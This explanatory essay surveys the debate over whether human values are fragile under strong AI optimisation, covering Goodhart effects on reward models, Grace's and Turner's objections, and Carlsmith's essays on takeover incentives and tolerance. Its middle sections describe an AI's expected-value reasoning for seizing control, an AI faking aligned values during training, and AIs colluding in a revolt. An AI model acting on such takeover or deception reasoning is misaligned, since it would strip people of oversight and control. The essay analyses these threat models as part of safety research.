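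A simple model gives part of the answer. Let the measured value of an option be U = V + E, where V is its true value and E is an error independent of V. Suppose first that V and E both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Because they have the same distribution, each accounts for half of the measured value on average, so an option that measures u has an expected true value of u/2. An option that measures 10 is worth only 5 on average, but it is still a better choice than one that measures 4.

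If E has heavier tails, huge errors are still rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The last column below uses a standard example, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Measured value U | Expected V if the error is normal | Expected V if the error is heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

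When errors are heavy-tailed, a little selection helps, but a lot of it loses the benefit. This is because an extreme total most likely comes from a single enormous error, whose size is unrelated to V. Under bell curves, two fairly large numbers are much more likely than one enormous one, so V supplies part of the total. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post that grew into a research paper, the change between these cases comes roughly where the tails go from shrinking faster than an exponential curve to shrinking more slowly.

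*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about an optimiser that accepts only options scoring above some threshold. If the error in the scores has heavy tails and the true value, V, has sufficiently lighter ones, then as the threshold rises, the expected V of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options. If the error has light enough tails and V has no upper limit, expected V grows without bound as the threshold rises. So in this model, only some kinds of small error are fatal.

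Kwa and his co-authors also looked at the errors in real systems. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The researchers had two small reward models score 30,000 strings of random text, and one of them also scored 16,000 passages written by a chatbot. The scores were mostly close to a bell curve, though one of the tests was ambiguous. The researchers then searched for text that would get an extreme score from the larger of the two models. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chatbot's ordinary output.

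That is mildly reassuring, but the researchers point out that errors do not seem to be independent in practice. Earlier experiments found that answers get worse when developers optimise too hard against a small reward model, which would not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent.

They give an example of how fragile the good result is. Let V be normal as before, and let the measure be perfectly accurate for every option whose true value is above 1 or below −1. For the middling options in between, add a normal error with variance 4. This measure is more accurate than one with that error everywhere, yet selecting on it works much worse. Options truly worth 10 are so rare that middling options with lucky errors vastly outnumber them among those that measure 10 or more. However high the threshold goes, the expected true value levels off at about 1. (The paper gives the limit as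 0, but the better middling options need less luck to pass, which makes it 1.)

The model also leaves out the danger that worries people most, extremal Goodhart proper, in which the relation between the measure and true value changes under unfamiliar conditions. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* instead treats the error as a kind of luck that inflates the top scores. A reviewer of the post gives the example of smiles, which are usually evidence that people are happy but would not be in a world with more lifeless copies of smiling faces than people. A coauthor agrees that this is the more important problem. Extremal Goodhart can also make things worse than average, which independent errors cannot do.

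Competition for resources is one way that could happen. A comment on the post describes a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which people care about several things that all draw on one budget. An optimiser told about only some of these things takes as much as it can from the others. For example, if it were told to maximise only money and health, it would give up all the chocolate to get more of them. The commenter objects that the model assumes you can never get more of one good thing without giving up some of another, which is untrue of most of life. The assumption is closer to true for an optimiser that has already made every improvement that requires no trade-off. In the same model, people who can keep changing the instructions end up fairly well off.

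Later work has looked for conditions that keep the damage small. According to the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Cassidy Laidlaw published a theorem in 2025 that limits the gap between measured and true reward. It applies if the two were well correlated under some trusted starting behaviour and the new behaviour does not make any outcome enormously more likely. But the second condition rules out most of what people would want a superintelligence for, unless the trusted behaviour is already very capable.

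### Faces without noses

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples concern the wrong kind of error. They show that value is lost when one of its components is removed entirely, which she thinks is a strange thing to call fragility. By that standard, she argues, human faces are fragile too, because a face without a nose no longer looks normal. Yet AI systems that learn from photographs of faces don't leave out the nose. Grace shows eight computer-generated faces, which she says she did not hand-pick, and all of them look like ordinary people, though she admits she once saw a generated face made of neon green goo.

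A philosopher who writes down human values from memory may leave out boredom, as a child drawing a face may leave out the nose. Grace suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept believing a small error would be disastrous after the method changed. She also finds it hard to describe a disastrous utility function that is very close to ours and that an AI might learn from plenty of human examples. For example, valuing satisfaction slightly too much compared with joy doesn't obviously seem disastrous.

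Nate Soares replied that he would be impressed when the image an AI rated most face-like looked human. Defenders of Grace answered that face generators produce typical faces rather than the most face-like image possible. One such generator, when asked for its single most probable face, produces a normal one. When researchers instead adjust an image to activate part of an image-recognition network as strongly as possible, they often get noise and strange patterns.

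The defenders are right about face generators, but the analogy is limited because producing a typical example is much easier than finding a very good one. An AI meant to plan the future would have to find very good outcomes, which requires a score that stays accurate for outcomes unlike anything in the training data. A language model that can describe what people value, or imitate a decent person in everyday conversation, has passed a test like the face generator's. But nobody has tested one by letting it rearrange the world to maximise what it has learned.

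Another reply is that an AI can know what people value without caring about it. Grace accepts a version of this worry. An AI might work out that it is in training and pretend to have the values its developers want, and its real goals could then be almost anything. If that doesn't happen, she thinks the remaining error could be very small. Her objection is therefore stronger against the claim that human values are too complex for a machine to learn than against the worry that training won't make the machine act on them.

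### How hard, and by what process

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thought that both sides in an earlier round of this debate had left out part of the question. He argued that fragility is how much the outcome changes when you alter the motives of whoever is shaping it, and that this depends on how those motives lead to the outcome. Even if two people agree exactly on how wrong the AIs' values are, one who pictures a single AI taking over the world within days will call value fragile, while one who pictures many AIs that people keep correcting may say it isn't.

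One of Turner's examples is a quantiliser, an AI that picks at random from the better options instead of taking the best. Suppose that one option in a million scores highest on the AI's measure but would be a disaster. A maximiser that finds this option will always choose it, while a quantiliser that picks at random from the top 1 per cent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. Turner also considers AIs that ask for permission before doing anything drastic, which would leave people steering the future through the AI.

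Turner also mentions a mathematical limit on the harm. Suppose the AI's score for every possible outcome is within 1 point of the true score. The outcome it scores highest can then be at most 2 points worse than the true best, because the AI can overrate the first by at most 1 point and underrate the second by at most 1 point. This holds however hard the AI optimises, though if it chooses repeatedly, the loss can be 2 points each time. An error that is small everywhere therefore causes only a small loss in a single choice. The danger comes from errors that are small in familiar cases and large elsewhere.

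So it matters what "small" means. In the best reply to Turner, a commenter argued that two sets of values might look close to a human but be far apart in the terms an AI uses to represent the world, or the reverse. He wanted to ask which kinds of closeness protect value, so that the answer could be reused in different scenarios. Turner liked this framing but wasn't sure there were good theorems to find.

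People may not choose gentler optimisation even if it would be safer. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky generally expects extreme optimisation of some kind unless civilisation collapses or people actively coordinate to prevent it. An AI that settles for a plan in the top 1 per cent will usually do worse by its own measure than one that looks for the best plan, and a company or country in a race might not accept that. Turner's point shows that imperfect values need not lead to a bad outcome, but someone still has to build the safer process and maintain it.

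### How much of the case for AI risk needs fragility

In August 2024 Carlsmith gave a more careful definition of fragility. Value is fragile if, whenever two agents have slightly different values on reflection, a future optimised very intensely for one of them is likely to be worth little to the other. Values on reflection are what someone would hold after learning more and resolving their inner conflicts. The definition leaves open whether different agents would reach the same values by reflecting. Carlsmith did not claim to know whether value is fragile in this sense, and asked for more rigorous work on the question.

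He also complained that paperclips are an unfair example. An AI that wants only paperclips has values so unlike ours that its future would be worthless to us even if it optimised quite gently. A more relevant case is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimise before it behaved very differently from how we wanted.

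Fragility most directly supports the claim that the future would be bad after an AI with imperfect values took over, and has less to do with why an AI would take over at all. Suppose an AI scores the future it would create by seizing control at 100, a failed attempt at 0, and a future that humans run at 99. If it is certain to succeed and has no objection to the means, it gains a point by seizing control. Carlsmith observes that this reasoning could apply even to an AI with excellent values, unless those values include a strong objection to taking power.

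Fragility matters a great deal when a takeover might fail, because it can give an otherwise fairly contented AI little to lose. If humans would find the AI's ideal future worthless, the AI may find theirs worthless too. With the scores above, the AI should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is more than 99 per cent. If it instead gives the human-run future a score of 5, any chance above 5 per cent is enough.

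Carlsmith lists several things that could weaken this conclusion. The AI might care mainly about finishing its current task, or might get most of what it wants from a small share of the universe. It might refuse to lie or kill to get its way. Humans might never optimise their own future to the extreme. He is less sure that spreading power among many agents would help, although people often feel that it would. If one AI fills its share of the universe with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumb-tacks, someone who wants none of these is no better off.

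People can also worry about AI without assuming that value is fragile. They might think that a fairly wide range of values would lead to a good future, but that developers control an AI's goals too poorly to get even within that range. This worry depends on how well training works, not only on the fact that an AI could have bad goals, since, as Carlsmith remarks, guns can shoot at all sorts of targets, but that doesn't mean we can't aim them.

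He suggests that humans could make a takeover less tempting by caring about how things go for AIs, or by making credible promises to share power with them. In the example, if such a promise raised the AI's score for a human-run future from 5 to 60, the AI would need a better than 60 per cent chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, even though its values would be no closer to ours.

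## Carlsmith's second essay: can other humans be trusted either?

Other people's values differ a little from yours, just as an AI's might, and their descendants' may differ more. Robin Hanson has pressed this point against people who fear AI, and Carlsmith took it further in *An even deeper atheism*, published on 11 January 2024.

### Hanson's charge

Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" the AIs, which means treating them as a hostile out-group because they are different. Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, an essay from two days earlier. In his reconstruction, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill and steal, and to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks they are wrong about both, so he attributes the extra fear to partiality towards their own group.

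Hanson expects developers to build AIs that fit into roles made for humans, and expects laws and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument. An AI can do a person's job without sharing that person's values, and laws that protect humans may stop working if AIs hold most of the hard power.

Carlsmith is more interested in what Hanson says about future humans. Values have changed a great deal since ancient Greece, and Hanson thinks this was due more to competition, chance and economic change than to reasoning. If this continues, people ten generations from now may have values we would dislike, even without AI. Hanson adds that we are glad the Greeks didn't make us more like them.

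Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. If we carelessly created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad we hadn't interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they left our values alone. Perhaps Aristotle, who defended slavery, would have changed his mind after hearing the arguments against it. But if reasoning had as little to do with how values have changed since then as Hanson believes, the Greeks might be horrified by us however long they thought about it, and our descendants might horrify us in the same way. For someone who wants a good future, that is a reason to control future values more.

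This conclusion makes Carlsmith uneasy. In *When "yang" goes wrong*, the essay before the one on Hanson, Carlsmith observes that in a simplified version of Yudkowsky's picture, humans and paperclip maximisers both want to rule the universe and differ only in what they would do with it. The picture also weakens a common reason for leaving power to someone else. You might want Abraham Lincoln to be president because he is wiser than you. But if advanced technology could make each of you as wise as you liked, you would differ mainly in what you care about, and you would presumably prefer your own values.

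### From other people to your own later self

Yudkowsky holds that a good future needs human values in control, but that doesn't mean any human's values would do, and few people would want Stalin's. Carlsmith asks how many other people's values Yudkowsky's reasoning rules out.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy to see people live in experience machines, or to have the best experience repeated forever. These are among the futures Yudkowsky used to show how value could be lost. If the friends still held these views on reflection, they would be paperclippers relative to Yudkowsky. Carlsmith himself dislikes experience machines, but he would give up a lot to have a universe of bliss instead of one of paperclips.

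People who agree about ordinary life can want very different things once they have enough power. The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a stretch of track. Any of the trains will take you from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but after that one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, which are far apart. Similarly, most moral systems tell people to give to charity and not to steal from the poor, and they disagree only in extreme cases.

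Carlsmith's example is two kinds of utilitarian. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, minus suffering, while negative utilitarians only want as little suffering as possible. Both would pay for pain relief, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it. The classical utilitarian has more to lose in this conflict, because an empty universe contains none of the happiness they want. A strict negative utilitarian should like a universe of pure bliss as much as an empty one, since neither contains suffering, and would object only to whatever suffering came with creating the blissful one.

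Classical utilitarians might even split into groups, each wanting to fill the universe with a slightly different kind of perfect pleasure. If a small change in the definition of happiness reduces value as sharply as Yudkowsky suggested, each group would find the others' universes nearly worthless.

Yudkowsky thinks that nothing outside an AI would correct its values, and Soares expects early AIs to have conflicting drives, and goals that depend on how they happen to resolve them. Carlsmith points out that the same is true of humans. Many people also care mostly about themselves and their families, and two complete egoists want different things even if their psychology is identical.

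The same reasoning can extend to your future self. If only your exact values are safe, you can't trust the person you will be after reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion, so only your present self could safely rule the universe.

Carlsmith says this is neither Yudkowsky's view nor his own, and he thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips. He is describing the conclusion that certain premises push toward: that capable agents seek power, that someone will optimise the future very hard, that small differences in values are ruinous under such optimisation, and that nothing outside us guides moral reflection. Anyone who wants to avoid that conclusion has to weaken a premise or add a fact about humans, which he doesn't think is necessarily difficult.

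Two years later, a commenter on LessWrong was still grateful to the essay for making this argument explicit. In the commenter's version, if extreme optimisation for anything but your own exact values makes a very bad world, you should fear other humans gaining power in roughly the way you fear a paperclipper gaining it. This argument is valid, but its premise, the broad claim about extremal Goodhart, holds only for some kinds of error.

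### Would people agree if they thought for long enough?

The simplest reply is that people's values would converge on reflection. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, and he suggests that deep atheists in particular should suspect it is wishful thinking.

Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect humans to agree about values. He thinks evolution gives human brains the same basic design, because a complex organ needs many genes working together, and sexual reproduction would keep breaking up the combination unless nearly everyone carried those genes. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, one of his characters says that two people might mean different things by "right", since neither can fully inspect their own moral standards. The other replies that if the meanings are close enough, they can still argue about the same question. Yudkowsky also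 writes that even a psychopath shares a moral framework with us if, fully informed, he would take a pill to stop being a psychopath. He would reserve the claim that two agents have nothing to argue about for paperclip maximisers, and advises against making it about people whose arguments you dislike.

But a shared brain design allows for many differences in what people care about, and one reader asked what data supported the claim of unity. Another didn't think a psychopath would want paperclips on reflection, but didn't expect to be happy, or perhaps even to exist, in the world the psychopath chose. People may differ less than their philosophies suggest. They disagree in surveys about risking one life to save ten, but a commenter guessed that they would act much more alike if their jobs required them to make the choice. Even if that is right, it concerns choices of a kind people already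 face.

Yudkowsky's best-known proposal requires only partial agreement. In *Coherent extrapolated volition* (2004), he suggested that an AI should work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and then act where those wishes agree. He has since denied ever saying that this process gives a single outcome. Where people would reach different conclusions on reflection, he wants the AI to keep acceptable options open rather than choose between them. If our two utilitarians both wanted to cure a painful disease, the AI could cure it, but it could not decide for them whether to fill the galaxies with bliss or leave them empty.

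This is a reasonable way to handle disagreement, but it works only as far as people's wishes overlap. According to the LessWrong Wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, one of the proposal's main problems is that human values may not converge, and Yudkowsky considered the 2004 version obsolete almost immediately. He later returned to extrapolated volition, describing it as something to do with a very advanced AI if you were extremely confident that you could aim the AI at such a complicated target.

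Stafiniak argues that value isn't fragile whether or not people as different as Aztec priests and modern Norwegians would converge on the same values. If they would, a huge range of starting points leads to those values. If they wouldn't, there is no single set of human values for an AI to miss. The first argument is a good point about humans, but an AI might start outside that range. The second doesn't help either, because each person still has values of their own to lose.

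### Caring about what other people want

One of Carlsmith's readers had the better idea that your values and mine may stay compatible because part of what I want is for you to get what you want. The more power I have, the more of it I use to give you that, so our values don't diverge. The reader compared this to tying the two ends of something together so that they can't separate.

Parents and friends often want things in this way, so the account is realistic for at least some human motives. The reader admitted that it isn't obvious the wish would survive reflection, though it might if you picked the right person. People also make exceptions. A parent who wants his daughter to have what she wants may make one for heroin or a different religion, and someone with unlimited power could insist on every exception.

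Another commenter imagined a world where everyone wants plenty of tasty food for themselves and nobody minds if others starve. Each person is a paperclipper from the others' point of view, yet they can all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone. The commenter concluded that it is sometimes enough for your values to be included, even if they aren't in control.

The example works because people can eat only so much. Ten people who each want ten meals can share a hundred meals and all be satisfied. If each wants as many meals as possible, every meal one person gets is a loss to somebody else, though they might still prefer a fair share to a fight. Inclusion also fails when people want something for the whole universe, like a negative utilitarian who wants no suffering anywhere. Carlsmith adds that if limited appetites make humans safe for one another, developers might try to give AIs limited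 appetites too.

A third group of readers thought Carlsmith's imaginary sceptic trusted himself too much. One wrote that power corrupts, and that he wouldn't trust even his present self with unlimited power. He didn't know how to make moral progress except by arguing with people who had about as much power as he did. On this view, a dictator is a problem partly because nobody can correct him, and nobody could correct you either if you had his power. Somebody replied that a few people probably could be trusted with absolute power, but that we couldn't identify them beforehand.

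This avoids the absurd conclusion that you personally must take over. But it doesn't show that everyone else is safe, or solve the hard problem of keeping power spread among people who can correct one another.

### Are more people bad for you?

Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, thought the argument proved too much. He agreed with Carlsmith that if agents indifferent to you hold nearly all the power, you shouldn't be surprised when they treat you badly. But he suspected that people also believe something stronger, that each powerful agent who doesn't share our values makes us worse off. On that view, if humans don't share one another's values either, ordinary population growth should be bad for us, because it reduces each person's share of power. Barnett doubted that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion.

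Barnett doubted it for AIs too. Suppose 72 billion AIs of roughly human ability join 8 billion humans, so that humans make up a tenth of the population. If everyone gets an equal share of world output, each human is still better off as long as total output rises more than tenfold. He thought larger populations make people richer on average, because they bring more invention, specialisation and trade. But he acknowledged that things could go very badly if the AIs were warlike, were not part of our culture or formed a coalition against humans.

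A commenter answered that Carlsmith was discussing what people would do with the power to rearrange galaxies, whereas population growth happens in ordinary life, where people's concerns overlap a great deal. Hardly anyone wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, the commenter said, and most people care at least somewhat about others for their own sake. Perhaps one person in a hundred doesn't, and will lie or steal whenever it benefits them. The commenter thought such people already did a lot of damage and dreaded a population in which 90 per cent were like that.

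Barnett replied that people are mostly selfish even now, and get along because trade and law make it in their interest to do so. Adam Smith observed that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher and the baker. A selfish person who cheats may get caught, and others will then refuse to deal with him. The other commenter agreed that bakers work for money, but thought the economy also relies on people behaving decently when they could get away with cheating.

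They are both partly right about ordinary life, and Barnett's example refutes the idea that every newcomer with different values is a threat. But the incentives he describes work only while the stronger party gains from trading and has something to fear from cheating, so they give humans little protection from AIs that could produce everything more cheaply alone and take what they wanted without risk. Barnett said he would probably favour slowing AI down if he shared Yudkowsky's view that it would very likely kill everyone.

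### From values to the balance of power

Carlsmith similarly suggests thinking about AI alignment less as a problem of values and more as one of the balance of power. Humans never had a shared utility function. They live together partly because of shared norms, and partly because courts, elections, rival powers and the need to cooperate prevent any one person from ruling everybody. So we don't usually have to ask whether a neighbour could be trusted with absolute power. An AI that takes over the universe and optimises it to the limit is frightening, but so is a person who does the same.

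Carlsmith warns that this balance can be false comfort, because AI might destroy it. He also objects to the view, held by some people, that the problem is solved if there are many competing AIs instead of a single dictator. Many AIs with worthless goals, he argues, may be little better than one. Having more of them doesn't greatly raise the chance that one shares our values if very few possible goals match those values and nobody is good at steering AIs toward them. The AIs might also make peace with one another and leave humans out, since humans would have nothing to offer them and no way to defend themselves.

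Hanson's defenders question the last step. One commenter compared AIs to clever people. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they never do because they have no particular loyalty to one another. An AI that plans a revolt also has to tell other AIs, and any of them might report it. Another commenter replied that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably on our side. Otherwise, humans could fare just as badly among divided AIs as among united ones.

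Carlsmith concludes that goodness needs enough power to protect itself, but doesn't need to be a dictator.

### People who like paperclips

In his next essay, *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser), Carlsmith separates two fears that people often treat as one. The first is that AIs will kill us and take our things. The second is that they will gain power peacefully and fill the future with things we consider worthless.

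Carlsmith imagines a group of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and buy the paperclips with their own money, then stack them in their garages. Most liberals would leave them alone, as they would someone who collects stamps or watches bad television. A strict utilitarian might object that the garages could hold something that gives more pleasure. A utilitarian with enough power even has a reason to kill everyone, because the matter in human bodies could produce more pleasure in another form.

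So human ethics includes more than a preference for some uses of matter over others. Carlsmith calls the extra part niceness, which means giving some weight to what other agents want because they want it. Yudkowsky recognises niceness too. He once asked the interviewer Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by slow-moving aliens who had something like factory farms, and accepted that Fridman would not simply slaughter them to escape. Niceness has limits, and Carlsmith would not let anyone torture people or digital minds at home. But he thinks if the aliens only made paperclips and hurt nobody, Fridman should mostly leave them alone.

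In Carlsmith's next, harder case, the paperclip lovers work hard, have many children and come to own most of the economy without cheating anyone. They will always respect everybody's rights and leave others plenty of room, but they will turn most of the reachable universe into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. Still, he compares it to losing a race to settle empty land, while he compares the first fear to being invaded. Invasion can justify violence in a way that losing a fair race does not.

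This distinction matters for deciding whose wishes should count. Yudkowsky wanted the programmers of a world-changing AI to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, not only their own, partly for the sake of fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith asks why the list should stop at humans if we already share the world with AIs whose interests matter morally. Leaving them out for not being human would be prejudice, and if we left them out because their values differ from ours, the same reasoning would exclude many humans and eventually everyone except the programmers.

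Tolerance may be useful as well as right. Free countries attract talented people, and Carlsmith notes that many European scientists, some of them German, worked on the American atomic bomb rather than for the Nazis. He thinks there may be a period when humans and AIs have comparable power, when each would gain from being able to trust the other. Yudkowsky tends to expect one side to have all the power, and it would then have little practical reason to be tolerant.

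Carlsmith doesn't think tolerance is enough for a good future. A society could respect property and pass its laws democratically while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared. To prevent that, some of the people or AIs who care about these things would need enough power to preserve them.
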